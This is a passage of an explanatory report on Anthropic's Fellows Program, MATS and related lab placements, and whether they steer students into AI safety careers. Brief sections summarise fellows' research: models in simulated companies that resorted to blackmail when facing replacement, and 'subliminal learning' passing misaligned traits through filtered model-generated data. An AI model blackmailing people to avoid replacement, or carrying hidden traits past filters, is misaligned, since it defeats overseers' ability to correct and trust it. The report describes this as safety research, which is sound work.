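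The team also found that word order mattered. When a model was learning who the first president of an invented country was, a sentence that put the name before the office had no more influence than the name alone. Other researchers later fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other. Their independent result is good evidence that the method had detected a real effect.

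The work relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research, and Nelson Elhage built the core software. The students could therefore apply university research to models and training data that a university would not have had, and Anthropic could watch them work on a hard problem at full scale.

Anil later finished his doctorate and became a research scientist on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, without going through any known formal program. Grosse had been publishing with him since 2019, so he could tell Anthropic much more about Anil than an internship host learns in a summer, though as Anil's advisor he was not a neutral judge.

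### Whether there were internships

Anthropic does not appear to have run a formal research internship for doctoral students between 2022 and 2024. The company says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it does not currently offer internships. This is weak evidence about earlier years, when its policy could have been different.

There is also no sign that two Stanford graduates on Anthropic's staff interned there first. Jesse Mu finished his computer science doctorate in 2023. While earning it, he spent time at MIT, Meta's research lab FAIR and DeepMind, but he does not mention Anthropic. Alex Tamkin, who had the same Stanford advisor, Noah Goodman, became a research scientist at Anthropic. His FAR.AI profile does not mention an earlier placement at the company. Both co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking*.

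Some doctoral students, including Anil and Bae, did work at the company. It is unclear whether any came from Berkeley, since short biographies can leave out a summer job.

Mu's career also shows a limit of conversion rates. DeepMind and Meta could see his work while he was a student, but Anthropic hired him. He would count in DeepMind's and Meta's figures as someone who didn't stay, even if his experience there helped him get the job.

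Anthropic may have felt little need for a special route. It says about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, and about half have doctorates. People from other fields, for whom it had designed the residency, could evidently also get in through ordinary applications.

### What a fixed program could add

Anthropic had no regular intake, so a student's chances depended heavily on knowing someone there. Anil and Bae had an advisor inside the company. Students at New York University had a possible contact in Samuel Bowman. According to Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, he led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 and is on long-term leave to work at Anthropic. But Bowman wrote on his page *Advising and Admissions* that he was not recruiting new students or visitors for the 2023–24 or 2024–25 academic years.

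A Berkeley or Stanford student without such a contact could apply to a residency posting that had no start date, or write to a researcher and hope for a reply. A program with a published deadline gives people without contacts a better chance. Anthropic set a deadline of January 20, 2025 for its first group of Fellows.

Pay matters most to people who have just left university. Enrolled students may be able to live on university funding during an outside project if their advisor agrees, but new graduates have to find the money elsewhere. Anthropic did not publish what it paid residents or student collaborators, so applicants could not easily tell whether they could afford to accept a place. With a standard stipend, they would know before applying.

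Computing power limits what an outsider can study. The search through 10 million passages was possible only with access to Anthropic's models and training data. A program can give every participant a computing budget without giving them access to the lab's own systems. Anthropic expects Fellows to work mainly with open models and public interfaces.

A student who collaborates from a university and works with public models can more easily keep building on a project after the collaboration ends. Bowman co-wrote a paper during an internship at Google and could not take any code or data with him when he left.

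Informal arrangements also made it hard to compare people. Grosse had known Anil for years, Hubinger worked with Hu for only part of a gap year, and Schaeffer was one of 34 authors. If Anil, Hu and Schaeffer had applied for the same job, Anthropic would have had much more evidence about some than others. A program can give participants equal time and similar tasks. Anthropic wanted each of its first 10 to 15 Fellows to produce a safety paper as first or joint first author, which makes it clearer who did most of the work. Mentors could still disagree about what counts as a good paper.

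## The Anthropic Fellows Program

In December 2024 Anthropic announced a regular program for outside collaborations, which it had previously arranged case by case. Fellows spend several months on a research project mentored by an Anthropic researcher, try to publish the result, and may then be offered a permanent job. They are not Anthropic employees. Anthropic says more than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026, and it has published rough figures for how many wrote papers and how many it hired.

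### Three designs in two years

Anthropic planned the first cohort as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It has since changed the length of the fellowship twice.

| | Announced December 2024 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | Two months, with a possible four more | Four months, with a possible extension |
| First start date | March 2025 | October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Planned intake | 10 to 15 | Not published | Not published |
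| Weekly stipend in the United States | Unclear | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Computing and research budget | Unclear | About $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month for computing, plus other expenses |

The 2026 stipend is 83% higher than the 2025 one. A fellow now earns about $67,000 in four months, while a 2025 fellow who got the extension would have earned about $55,000 in six. Including computing, each fellow costs roughly $127,000, not counting benefits or the mentor's time. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship has the same weekly stipend and a computing budget of up to the same amount, so applicants have little financial reason to prefer one lab over the other.

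Under the mid-2025 design, the fellowship began with a trial period of about two months. Fellows were to start in mid- or late October, spend the first week meeting mentors and choosing projects, and learn in mid-December whether they could stay until April. Anthropic told applicants that extensions depended on how well the collaboration was going, and in an advertisement for someone to run the program, it described the basis as "progress and performance."

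That left about seven weeks of research before the decision, which is too short to finish most papers. Mentors could see how quickly a fellow got experiments running, whether the fellow used advice well, and whether they wanted to keep working together, but they could hardly tell whether the results would hold up. The timetable also gave fellows a reason to pick projects likely to produce something by December. Anthropic does not appear to have published its criteria, and the new program manager's duties included designing them, so mentors in the early cohorts may have applied different standards.

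In the 2026 program, every fellow gets four months from the start. Anthropic can still extend a fellowship, but a fellow whose first idea fails in week six now has time to try another without an extension.

### Getting in

Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that also hosts some of OpenAI's safety fellows, manages the applications and interviews as Anthropic's recruiting partner. It also runs the Berkeley workspace where many fellows work and mentors visit. Fellows can instead use a workspace in London, or work remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic has not said publicly how it divides the final choice of fellows among Constellation, the mentors and its own staff.

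Anthropic published the most detailed account of the selection process in mid-2025.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Coding test in Python | 90 minutes |
| Coding interview with no machine learning | 55 minutes |
| Research discussion with a team lead | 15 minutes |
| Take-home research project | 5 hours |
| Review of the take-home project | 30 minutes |

The stages took just over eight hours in total, including less than two and a half hours for the two coding tests. The shortest stage was the research discussion, in which the applicant brainstormed ideas with a leader of the Alignment Science team. Most of the evidence about applicants' research ability therefore came from the take-home project and from people who had worked with them.

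Anthropic collected written feedback from an applicant's references during the coding test and called references during the final stage. By default it contacted them without warning the applicant, so a doctoral student who had named an advisor but not yet told them about the application had to ask for notice. The 2026 process has the same outline, with a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion.

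Applicants were supposed to be interested in a permanent job at Anthropic. That criterion probably raises the share of fellows who join the company, because it discourages people who only want a few months of funding. The number of applicants and the acceptance rate are unknown.

### From a mentor's pitch to a paper

Anthropic's researchers propose the projects. The program manager collects the proposals, gets feedback on them and coordinates the choice of the best. Mentors then pitch the projects to the fellows, who pick one and shape it with the mentor. A fellow can therefore compare several problems and mentors before committing, while a student researcher at Google joins a project that already has a host.

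Because mentors pitch the projects, a successful one shows that the fellow can choose among good questions and answer one, but the mentor may deserve the credit for thinking of it. Like OpenAI's safety fellows, Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models, so their work shows little about how they would handle the lab's internal code.

According to Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini, who had moved there from Google, and Alwin Peng mentored fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian on a study of smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The fellows built AI agents that looked for flaws a thief could exploit. The agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and discovered two previously unknown ones. Anthropic took this to show that AI systems could carry out profitable attacks without human help.

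Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on interpretability with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Their method produces attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an output. They released the tools, so researchers outside Anthropic can alter a feature inside a supported model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Other fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs sometimes resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail when they faced replacement or their goals conflicted with the company's.

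A public result is useful to the fellow even if Anthropic makes no offer. Other employers can read the paper or try the tool, and a doctoral student may be able to include the work in a thesis, neither of which is possible with an intern's unpublished project.

### Subliminal learning

In one of the program's best-known projects, Alex Cloud and Minh Le studied whether a language model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. Their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans.

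In the experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers it produces. The student sometimes acquires the same preference, even though the training data never mentions owls. The trait can also affect how the student writes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example with cats in which the student answered with "Purrfect!" as well as naming the animal.

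Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not stop it. This matters because labs often train models on text written by other models, and may rely on filters to remove anything harmful. The effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model, so the numbers probably contain patterns specific to that model rather than a coded message that any model could learn from.

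Cloud, Le and their colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface, and also showed it in an open Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in one of Google's open Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient training method that adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that explanation is right, the risk may be smaller for developers who train all of a model's parameters. OpenAI does not disclose the details of its training service, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

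The dispute is about how far the finding extends, and it only slightly weakens the project as evidence for hiring decisions. The mentors could watch Cloud and Le establish a surprising effect, try to remove it with filters, and find a condition under which it disappeared.

In its postings, Anthropic credits both fellows but does not give their later jobs. In May 2026 a Minh Le, probably the same person, co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) with Marks and nine others. The paper follows up on the fellows' study of blackmail in simulated companies. If this is the same Le, he or she was still working with Anthropic's researchers about ten months after the subliminal learning paper, but may not have had a permanent job, because outside collaborators also appear on Anthropic's papers. Cloud is not an author of the May paper.

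### How many fellows joined

Anthropic has published several sets of results. The earliest cited here come from an unofficial summary of its announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.

| Source and date | Papers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic |
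| Job posting, January 2026 | Over 80% of "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% of previous cohorts received offers |
| Job posting, April 2026 | Over 80% of one earlier cohort produced papers | 25% to 50% of previous cohorts received offers |
| Announcement, autumn 2026 | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |

If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, at least 9 to 13 of them produced papers (over 80%) and at least 5 to 7 joined Anthropic (over 40%). The program was therefore a small source of staff in its first year, and one person's decision could change the hiring rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

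By autumn 2026, more than 130 fellows had published work. The number of hires is harder to calculate, because Anthropic counted only past cohorts and did not give their total size. At least 53 fellows were hired if 150 had finished, or at least 71 if 200 had. Either figure is far more than the number hired from the first cohort, though the hiring rate looks lower.

The fall from 40% to 35% may not be real. Both figures are minimums, so the true rates could be closer together or further apart. Fellows from recent cohorts have also had less time to start a job, especially if they had a degree to finish. Anthropic's autumn figure covers those who joined "to work full-time on AI safety," which, read literally, excludes fellows who joined other kinds of teams.

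The figures for papers have a similar problem. A fellow who started in July 2026 had little time to publish by autumn but seems to count toward the total of more than 200. Anthropic also changed its wording from producing papers to publishing work. The later measure may be easier to meet because work could include a tool or a blog post, but harder because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it.

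Anthropic's earlier job figures mix two measures. The January posting is about offers, while the announcement for the same cohorts is about people who joined. Both could be accurate if nearly everyone accepted, or someone may have used the terms loosely. The April range of 25% to 50% probably gives the lowest and highest offer rates among the cohorts. That range fits an overall hiring rate above 35% only if the overall offer rate was at least as high as the hiring rate.

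In a 2025 advertisement for a program manager, Anthropic went further, crediting the Fellows Program "and similar programs" with a majority of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires in recent months. This shows how much the team relied on the programs, but not how likely a fellow was to get a job. If the team had hired only five people in those months, three former fellows would have been a majority.

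The claim also covers similar programs, probably including MATS, since Nina Panickssery and Dan Valentine had both joined Anthropic after taking part in it. Anthropic gave no numbers and was advertising for someone to expand the program, but the claim is still good evidence that trial projects had become a main way onto this team. A Berkeley or Stanford student who wanted to join it in 2025 had reason to consider a fellowship before an ordinary application.

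Anthropic does not guarantee fellows job offers, and it has not explained who approves offers or whether fellows can skip any of its usual interviews. The program manager's duties include working with recruiters to place successful fellows at Anthropic or other safety organizations. Google's student researchers may not have someone whose job includes helping them find work.

### Students at Berkeley and Stanford

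Anthropic gives no figures by university, so it is unclear how many fellows were doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford. Paper bylines may not list universities either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) has three names in its byline and a note that the work took place during the fellowship, but no universities. The program has had more than 200 fellows and has a workspace in Berkeley, so it would be surprising if none had come from the two universities.

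The time commitment is the main obstacle for enrolled students. Under the program's first design, Anthropic accepted people with coursework or other obligations as long as they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. Few doctoral students could manage that in their early years, but a student who has finished courses might, if the advisor agreed to treat the project as part of the thesis.

The mid-2025 program was especially awkward for students because it began in the middle of the fall term, and they would not have known until December whether to take the spring off as well. The 2026 cohorts started in May, July and September, and the next begins in January. The May cohort comes closest to fitting into a summer. In April 2026 Anthropic invited people who couldn't commit to four months to apply and explain their constraints, so a student could ask for a shorter stay.

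Work authorization limits international students' options. In 2025 Anthropic supported students on F-1 visas who were eligible for full-time CPT or for Optional Practical Training, which students mostly use after graduating. For the 2026 cohorts, it has required applicants to have or obtain full-time work authorization themselves. Stanford Computer Science allows full-time CPT only in summer, so students who depend on CPT cannot join the January or September cohorts.

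Anthropic does not require applicants to have a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning. A second-year student can apply without first building a record, but a fifth-year student has no formal advantage over a software engineer or a physicist. Experience in machine learning research still counts in an applicant's favor. A doctorate helps mainly by giving students research practice, which they can demonstrate before they finish.

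Because the program has no degree requirement and Anthropic's permanent jobs require only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, a student could get an offer halfway through a doctorate. Google expects its student researchers to return to their universities, but an Anthropic fellow with an offer may have to choose between the job and the degree. Micah Carroll postponed a similar choice by taking leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI.

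Anthropic originally aimed the program at mid-career technical professionals. By September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school was promoting it to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially those finishing in December (USC Viterbi, 2026). For new graduates interested in safety research, the fellowship has become an alternative to starting a doctorate. It offers four months of supervision and a chance of a job, but not the several years a doctorate gives students to learn how to choose a research problem.

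### Expansion beyond safety

All the first fellows worked on safety. In January 2026 Anthropic was also advertising a security fellowship with the same pay and length but separate mentors, though Carlini mentored in both programs. For the security fellowship, Anthropic looked for people who had tested systems by attacking them, reported software vulnerabilities or earned rewards for finding bugs.

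By April, Anthropic had expanded the program to five tracks because it considered the safety fellowship a success.

| Track | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Oversight, robustness, interpretability, model welfare |
| AI security | Finding vulnerabilities, attacks and defenses |
| Reinforcement learning | Training and evaluating language models |
| Machine learning systems and performance | Large-scale engineering and distributed computing |
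| Economics and societal impacts | Jobs, economic effects, governance |

Anthropic later named the economics and policy track after the Anthropic Institute. Fellows in this track may study how AI affects labor markets or look for early warning signs of future risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*.

The program's purpose changed along with its size. As late as March 2026, Anthropic described it as a way to accelerate safety research and foster research talent. In the April posting, Anthropic said the aim was to foster talent in AI research and engineering. It still looked for safety fellows who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks, but in its general criteria it now asked only for a wish to make AI safe and beneficial for society.

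Better reinforcement learning can make a model safer, more capable or both, and faster training systems help with almost anything a lab does. A fellow who joins Anthropic from one of these tracks may never work on a safety team. Anthropic considers applicants for every track by default, so someone who applies mainly to do safety research could receive a place in another track. From mid-2026 on, the number of fellows therefore no longer measures how many people enter safety research. The earlier numbers don't show how many fellows would have entered it without the program.

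### Fellowships for scientists and philosophers

Anthropic is also recruiting academics to improve Claude's reasoning in their own fields through two fellowships that run from January 12 to May 8, 2027. One covers STEM, and the other, Conceptual Reasoning, covers philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law.

| | Safety fellowship | STEM | Conceptual Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Not needed | Required, plus several years' experience | Held or in progress, or equivalent research experience |
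| Main output | A public result, such as a paper | Evaluations, datasets and simulations | Evaluations and training environments |
| Pay for four months | About $67,000 | $100,000 to $167,000 | $100,000 to $167,000 |
| Default location | Berkeley, London or remote | San Francisco | San Francisco |

The STEM fellowship is closed to current doctoral students. Applicants need a doctorate and several years of experience, such as postdoctoral or faculty work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. More than 20 STEM fellows took part in a pilot earlier in 2026. Business Today, citing Anthropic, reported that their datasets and evaluations now influence how the company trains Claude.

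A Stanford philosophy student could apply for the Conceptual Reasoning fellowship before finishing a doctorate. The student might write hard ethical cases that test Claude's judgment, while an economist might write modeling problems with known answers. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers access to internal evaluation tools, which gives fellows a closer view of the company's work than safety fellows get from using public models. Their formal status is similar, though, because an outside company employs them.

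These fellowships are a less obvious route into safety work. A philosopher who helps Claude reason about ethics may make it less likely to behave badly, but the main task is to make Claude better at difficult intellectual work. The posting does not mention permanent jobs for fellows, although it allows some extensions.

### A residency for senior people

In autumn 2026 Anthropic also opened a residency for established technical leaders, such as professors in quantitative fields, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, who want to move into full-time work on making AI safe and beneficial. Anthropic's earlier residency did not require seniority.

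Residents choose a placement of six weeks, three months or six months. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. They need no background in machine learning, and Anthropic gives them study time, a mentor and a computing budget. It hopes each will be ready to continue in AI research full time, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Anthropic said that as models improve, the most important skills for AI researchers are becoming setting an agenda and recognizing which problems are worth the effort. It expects that senior people in quantitative fields will often have both already. Its autumn advertisement for ordinary fellows put more weight on the ability to carry out research. The senior program pays nearly twice as much as the ordinary one, even at the bottom of its range.

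The paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner provides some evidence for Anthropic's reasoning. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which search the literature, propose a way to train a model and run the experiment. The aim was to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests the system had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

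If AI can devise and run such experiments, a person who can only do the same is worth less to a lab. But the study is mixed evidence for the value of experienced judgment. When Chen and colleagues gave the automated researchers human ideas to start from, the results did not improve. The problems also came with clear scores, so nobody had to decide during the experiment what counted as success. The study did not test choosing a problem when no benchmark exists, which is closer to what Anthropic wants from its residents.

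Few doctoral students could qualify for the residency, but their advisors might, and could then recommend students to colleagues at Anthropic.

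## Did the programs steer students toward safety work?

More than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company to work on safety. The fellowship may have turned them into safety researchers, or Anthropic may have picked people who were heading for safety research anyway. Neither Anthropic nor any similar program appears to have published data that would show which. Partial evidence suggests that these programs often speed up participants' careers and improve their job prospects, and that many participants cared about safety before they applied.

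### Three ways to fill a safety team

A program can fill safety teams by admitting people who already care about safety. Anthropic asked for such people in its first residency. OpenAI's safety researchers, who take on fellows through MATS, list "genuine interest in AI safety" as essential. If those fellows later take safety jobs, the program did not steer them toward safety work, though it may have helped them get hired.

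A program can also steer students by offering only safety projects and mentors. Until Anthropic added other tracks to its fellowship in 2026, fellows who mainly wanted a way into a frontier lab had to spend months on safety research, and some may have found that they liked it.

The job offer itself may also steer participants toward safety work. The team that supervised a participant knows them best, so it is the most likely to want to hire them. If that team works on safety, the offer is for a safety job. The participant might accept because it is a good job at a famous lab, without changing their views about safety. This still counts as steering if they would otherwise have worked on something else, though the effect may not outlast the job.

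| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Admission | Applicants who narrowly missed a place enter safety work about as often as participants |
| Projects and mentors | Among people with similar interests, those given safety projects enter safety work more often than those given other projects |
| The job offer | Participants without an offer mostly return to their earlier fields, and those hired often leave safety when they change jobs |

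Labs could check some of this now. Anthropic considers applicants for all five of its tracks by default, so some people who would have accepted either safety or reinforcement learning will be placed in one and some in the other. OpenAI places residents partly according to which teams have time to supervise them, which also separates people with similar interests. Following both groups for a few years would be a fair test of how the projects affect what people work on later.

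Google's Brain Residency did not require safety work or offer a fixed list of safety projects, and about 5% of its first residents' papers were on interpretability. All three explanations predict that result.

### Thirty-five out of a hundred

If 100 people finish a program and 35 of them join a safety team, the program's effect depends on how many of those 35 would have joined one anyway. The program changed the careers of five people if that number is 30, but of 30 people if it is only five.

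| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a safety team | 35 | 35 |
| Would have joined one anyway | 30 | 5 |
| Joined because of the program | 5 | 30 |
| Share of the 35 whom the program steered | 14% | 86% |

The conversion rate into safety work is 35% in both cases, so the two cases can't be distinguished by counting where alumni work. The lab would need to know what similar people did without the program.

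A lab could compare its fellows with 100 similar applicants it had turned away. If 35% of the fellows joined safety teams and only five of the rejected applicants did, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is strong evidence of an effect. If 30 of the rejected applicants joined, the difference would be five points, with a margin of about 13, and the lab could not tell a small effect from none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point effect at the usual significance level, it would need about 1,400 people in each group. Anthropic's program has had a little over 200 fellows.

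These are also net figures. A program can draw some people into safety research and put others off it, so five extra recruits could be seven gained and two lost.

### What MATS alumni did next

MATS has published more about its alumni's careers than any of the three labs has about the careers of its participants. MATS is a useful comparison because many of its mentors work at those labs, though it trains people for the whole field.

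In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping a model's behavior safe even if its aims are not), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person worked on capabilities, meaning research to make models more powerful.

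The combined figure of 78% depends on who replied. The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni. The true share could range from 36%, if none of the 85 who did not reply worked on safety, to 90%, if all of them did.

Later counts suggest that the true figure was near the top of that range. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of its 446 alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, including independent researchers living on grants. In a call for applicants, MATS applied the 80% only to people who finished before 2025.

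In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay reached about the same figure from 647 public profiles of alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay classified the jobs quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, and warned readers to treat the result as a rough guide. The profiles cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and those who have left the field have less reason to do so.

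The share of MATS alumni at frontier labs is unclear. When a reader asked for it, MATS replied that staff on labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment and control category, which also included everyone else in such jobs. MATS's analysis of its 2025 alumni survey has a "frontier lab" column, with figures from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. But between 83% and 100% of each cohort also appear under AI safety organizations, so the categories overlap too much for the column to give the share employed at labs. Clay found that most fellowship alumni in safety worked for nonprofits, though several of the nine fellowships train people for policy work rather than technical research.

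MATS asked alumni what would have happened to their publications without the program, but not what would have happened to their careers. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, though MATS combined these two very different answers. Another 10% said the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

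Two replies are more informative about careers. One person wrote, "If not for MATS I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research," but was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another felt out of place in the AI safety community after MATS and became less involved. The program therefore seems to have moved at least one person toward safety work and at least one away from it.

When MATS asked in the 2025 survey how the program had helped, respondents most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). All of these help someone get a job they may have wanted from the start. A new interest in safety is not among the published answers, although MATS may not have offered it as an option.

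### People who would have come anyway

Of the respondents to the 2024 survey, 30% would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, calls this possibly the survey's most significant finding, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. Their willingness to work unpaid could also mean that they valued the program highly, but someone with little interest in safety seems unlikely to offer three months of unpaid work on it.

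MATS's recent selection process also favors people who are already close to the field. For its summer 2026 program, it scored applicants to its main research track as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It then reduced the research score according to how far the applicant's experience was from the projects they wanted. Directly relevant experience kept its full value, related experience kept 85%, and distant experience kept 60%. If two applicants both scored 80 for research before this reduction, one who had worked on similar safety problems would get 40 points toward the total, while one from a distant field would get 24. This is a sensible way to find people who can start work quickly, but it makes the program less likely to admit the people it could steer furthest toward safety work.

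Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, audited 17 of them, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

As a remedy, she proposes a regression discontinuity design, in which a program compares applicants it scored just above the cutoff with those it scored just below. The two groups should be about equally promising, so a large gap in their later careers would probably come from the program. She suggests checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can usually find out from public profiles.

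The design relies on scores being a poor guide near the cutoff, and some evidence suggests they are. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers at two points in time. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two researchers who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average."

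MATS's selection process would make the comparison harder. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and the 600 with the best scores on the main track could apply to individual mentors, who chose whom to take. MATS made about 120 offers. Applicants who passed the cutoff therefore had at most a 20% chance of a place on average, and those who only just passed probably had less. Even if MATS raised a participant's chance of a safety career by 30 percentage points, applicants just above and just below the cutoff would differ by no more than about six points. Comparing the mentors' last choices with the first people on their waiting lists would work better, though each list is short. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programs.

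Kidd replied to her that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there otherwise. He opposed choosing participants at random because mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants, and because he thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years. But as Thomas-Walters pointed out, a study of past applicants would not require changing who gets in.

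His point about speed matters for doctoral students. A fellowship may lead a student who would have joined a safety team after graduating to join two years earlier and leave the doctorate unfinished. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a doctorate for the foreseeable future and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. A count of people in safety work five years later would show no effect on that person, although the effect on the university would be large.

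### What came before the lab

In surveys, people already in the field gave more weight to influences that come before a job trial. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has run two such surveys. For the 2020 survey, it questioned about 200 people by invitation, mostly people its staff or advisors knew.

The 2023 survey covered lab employees, staff at safety and policy organizations, and promising newcomers. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without being given options. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Coefficient Giving's team was funding, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by one of the funder's grantmakers. Among these, university groups were named most often (25%), followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences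 (12%).

Coefficient Giving surveyed people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, partly to check the value of its own grants. Someone who joined a student group and then became a database engineer would not have received the survey. The results are decent evidence about what safety researchers remember as important, but they can't show how often student groups change people's plans.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* includes a more cautious estimate. Nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, they added the equivalent of about 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but even a strong supporter of such programs can make the case for them without claiming that they caused most of their alumni to enter the field.

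*Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, makes a similar point about a volunteer research program. The camp draws people who are already interested, so those who seem to progress quickly may not have needed it. This warning is more credible because the camp's organizers, who commissioned the assessment, and Yagudin, who had attended the camp, both had reasons to prefer a flattering result.

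Marius Hobbhahn was interested in AI safety long before he joined MATS. An early influence was *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, which someone gave him in his first week at university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He did not need steering toward safety by the time he joined MATS in 2023, but he credits the program with the existence of Apollo Research, the organization he then founded to test models for deception.

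At Berkeley, the earlier influence was often an advisor, such as Stuart Russell, or the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Rohin Shah, Scott Emmons, Sam Toyer, Micah Carroll and Paul Christiano had all worked on safety as Berkeley students before they went to a lab.

The center may not deserve the credit either. A student worried about AI may choose Berkeley because Russell is there, so selection could explain the center's apparent influence, as it could the labs'. Comparing the center's students with applicants who wanted to work there but went elsewhere would help, but Berkeley does not appear to have published such a comparison.

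Stanford's clearest contribution was MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Kidd was one of about five people in its pilot. The organizers chose people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety rather than taking open applications, so the first participants had already shown an interest in the subject.

No Berkeley or Stanford doctoral student appears to have publicly credited a lab placement with their move into safety. Melody Guan's statement about the Google Brain Residency comes closest, but it was not about safety, and she had not yet started at Stanford. Few students write publicly about how placements influenced them, so the lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that placements rarely change people's direction.

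### Whether safety researchers should join labs

A program that steers many students toward safety may still do harm if it sends them to the companies building the most powerful models. Safety researchers can make those models more useful and therefore more profitable. The standard example is Christiano's work on human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products. Kidd is "50-50" on whether it sped up capabilities unnecessarily.

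Some participants in safety programs also end up working on capabilities directly. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone speaking for MATS said that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs eight to one. The ratio was much higher in the 2024 survey, in which about 35 respondents had safety jobs and one worked on capabilities. Alumni may have changed jobs since then, or those who had left safety may have been less willing to reply.

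Another commenter defended the programs with hypothetical numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The argument works if the balance between the groups is what matters. But the program also increases the number of capabilities researchers by 5%, which is a loss if the main danger is that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe.

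One critic in the same discussion judges a program by the incentives in the jobs it leads to. The critic favors jobs in which people's main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and opposes sending people to places that reward building more powerful AI. By that standard, a lab's own fellowship is suspect even if every participant joins a safety team. A safety researcher whose friends, salary and shares are all tied to the company may find it harder to conclude that the company should stop.

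Another commenter suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI, which would make those efforts harmful on balance. The essay's author replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it with the wider concern about catastrophic risks, and doubted that the labs had sped up AI enough to outweigh that benefit. No one can observe what would have happened without the movement. The author does not recommend lab jobs for everyone, however. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues in its summary that many of the latest hires at large safety organizations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by building new organizations.

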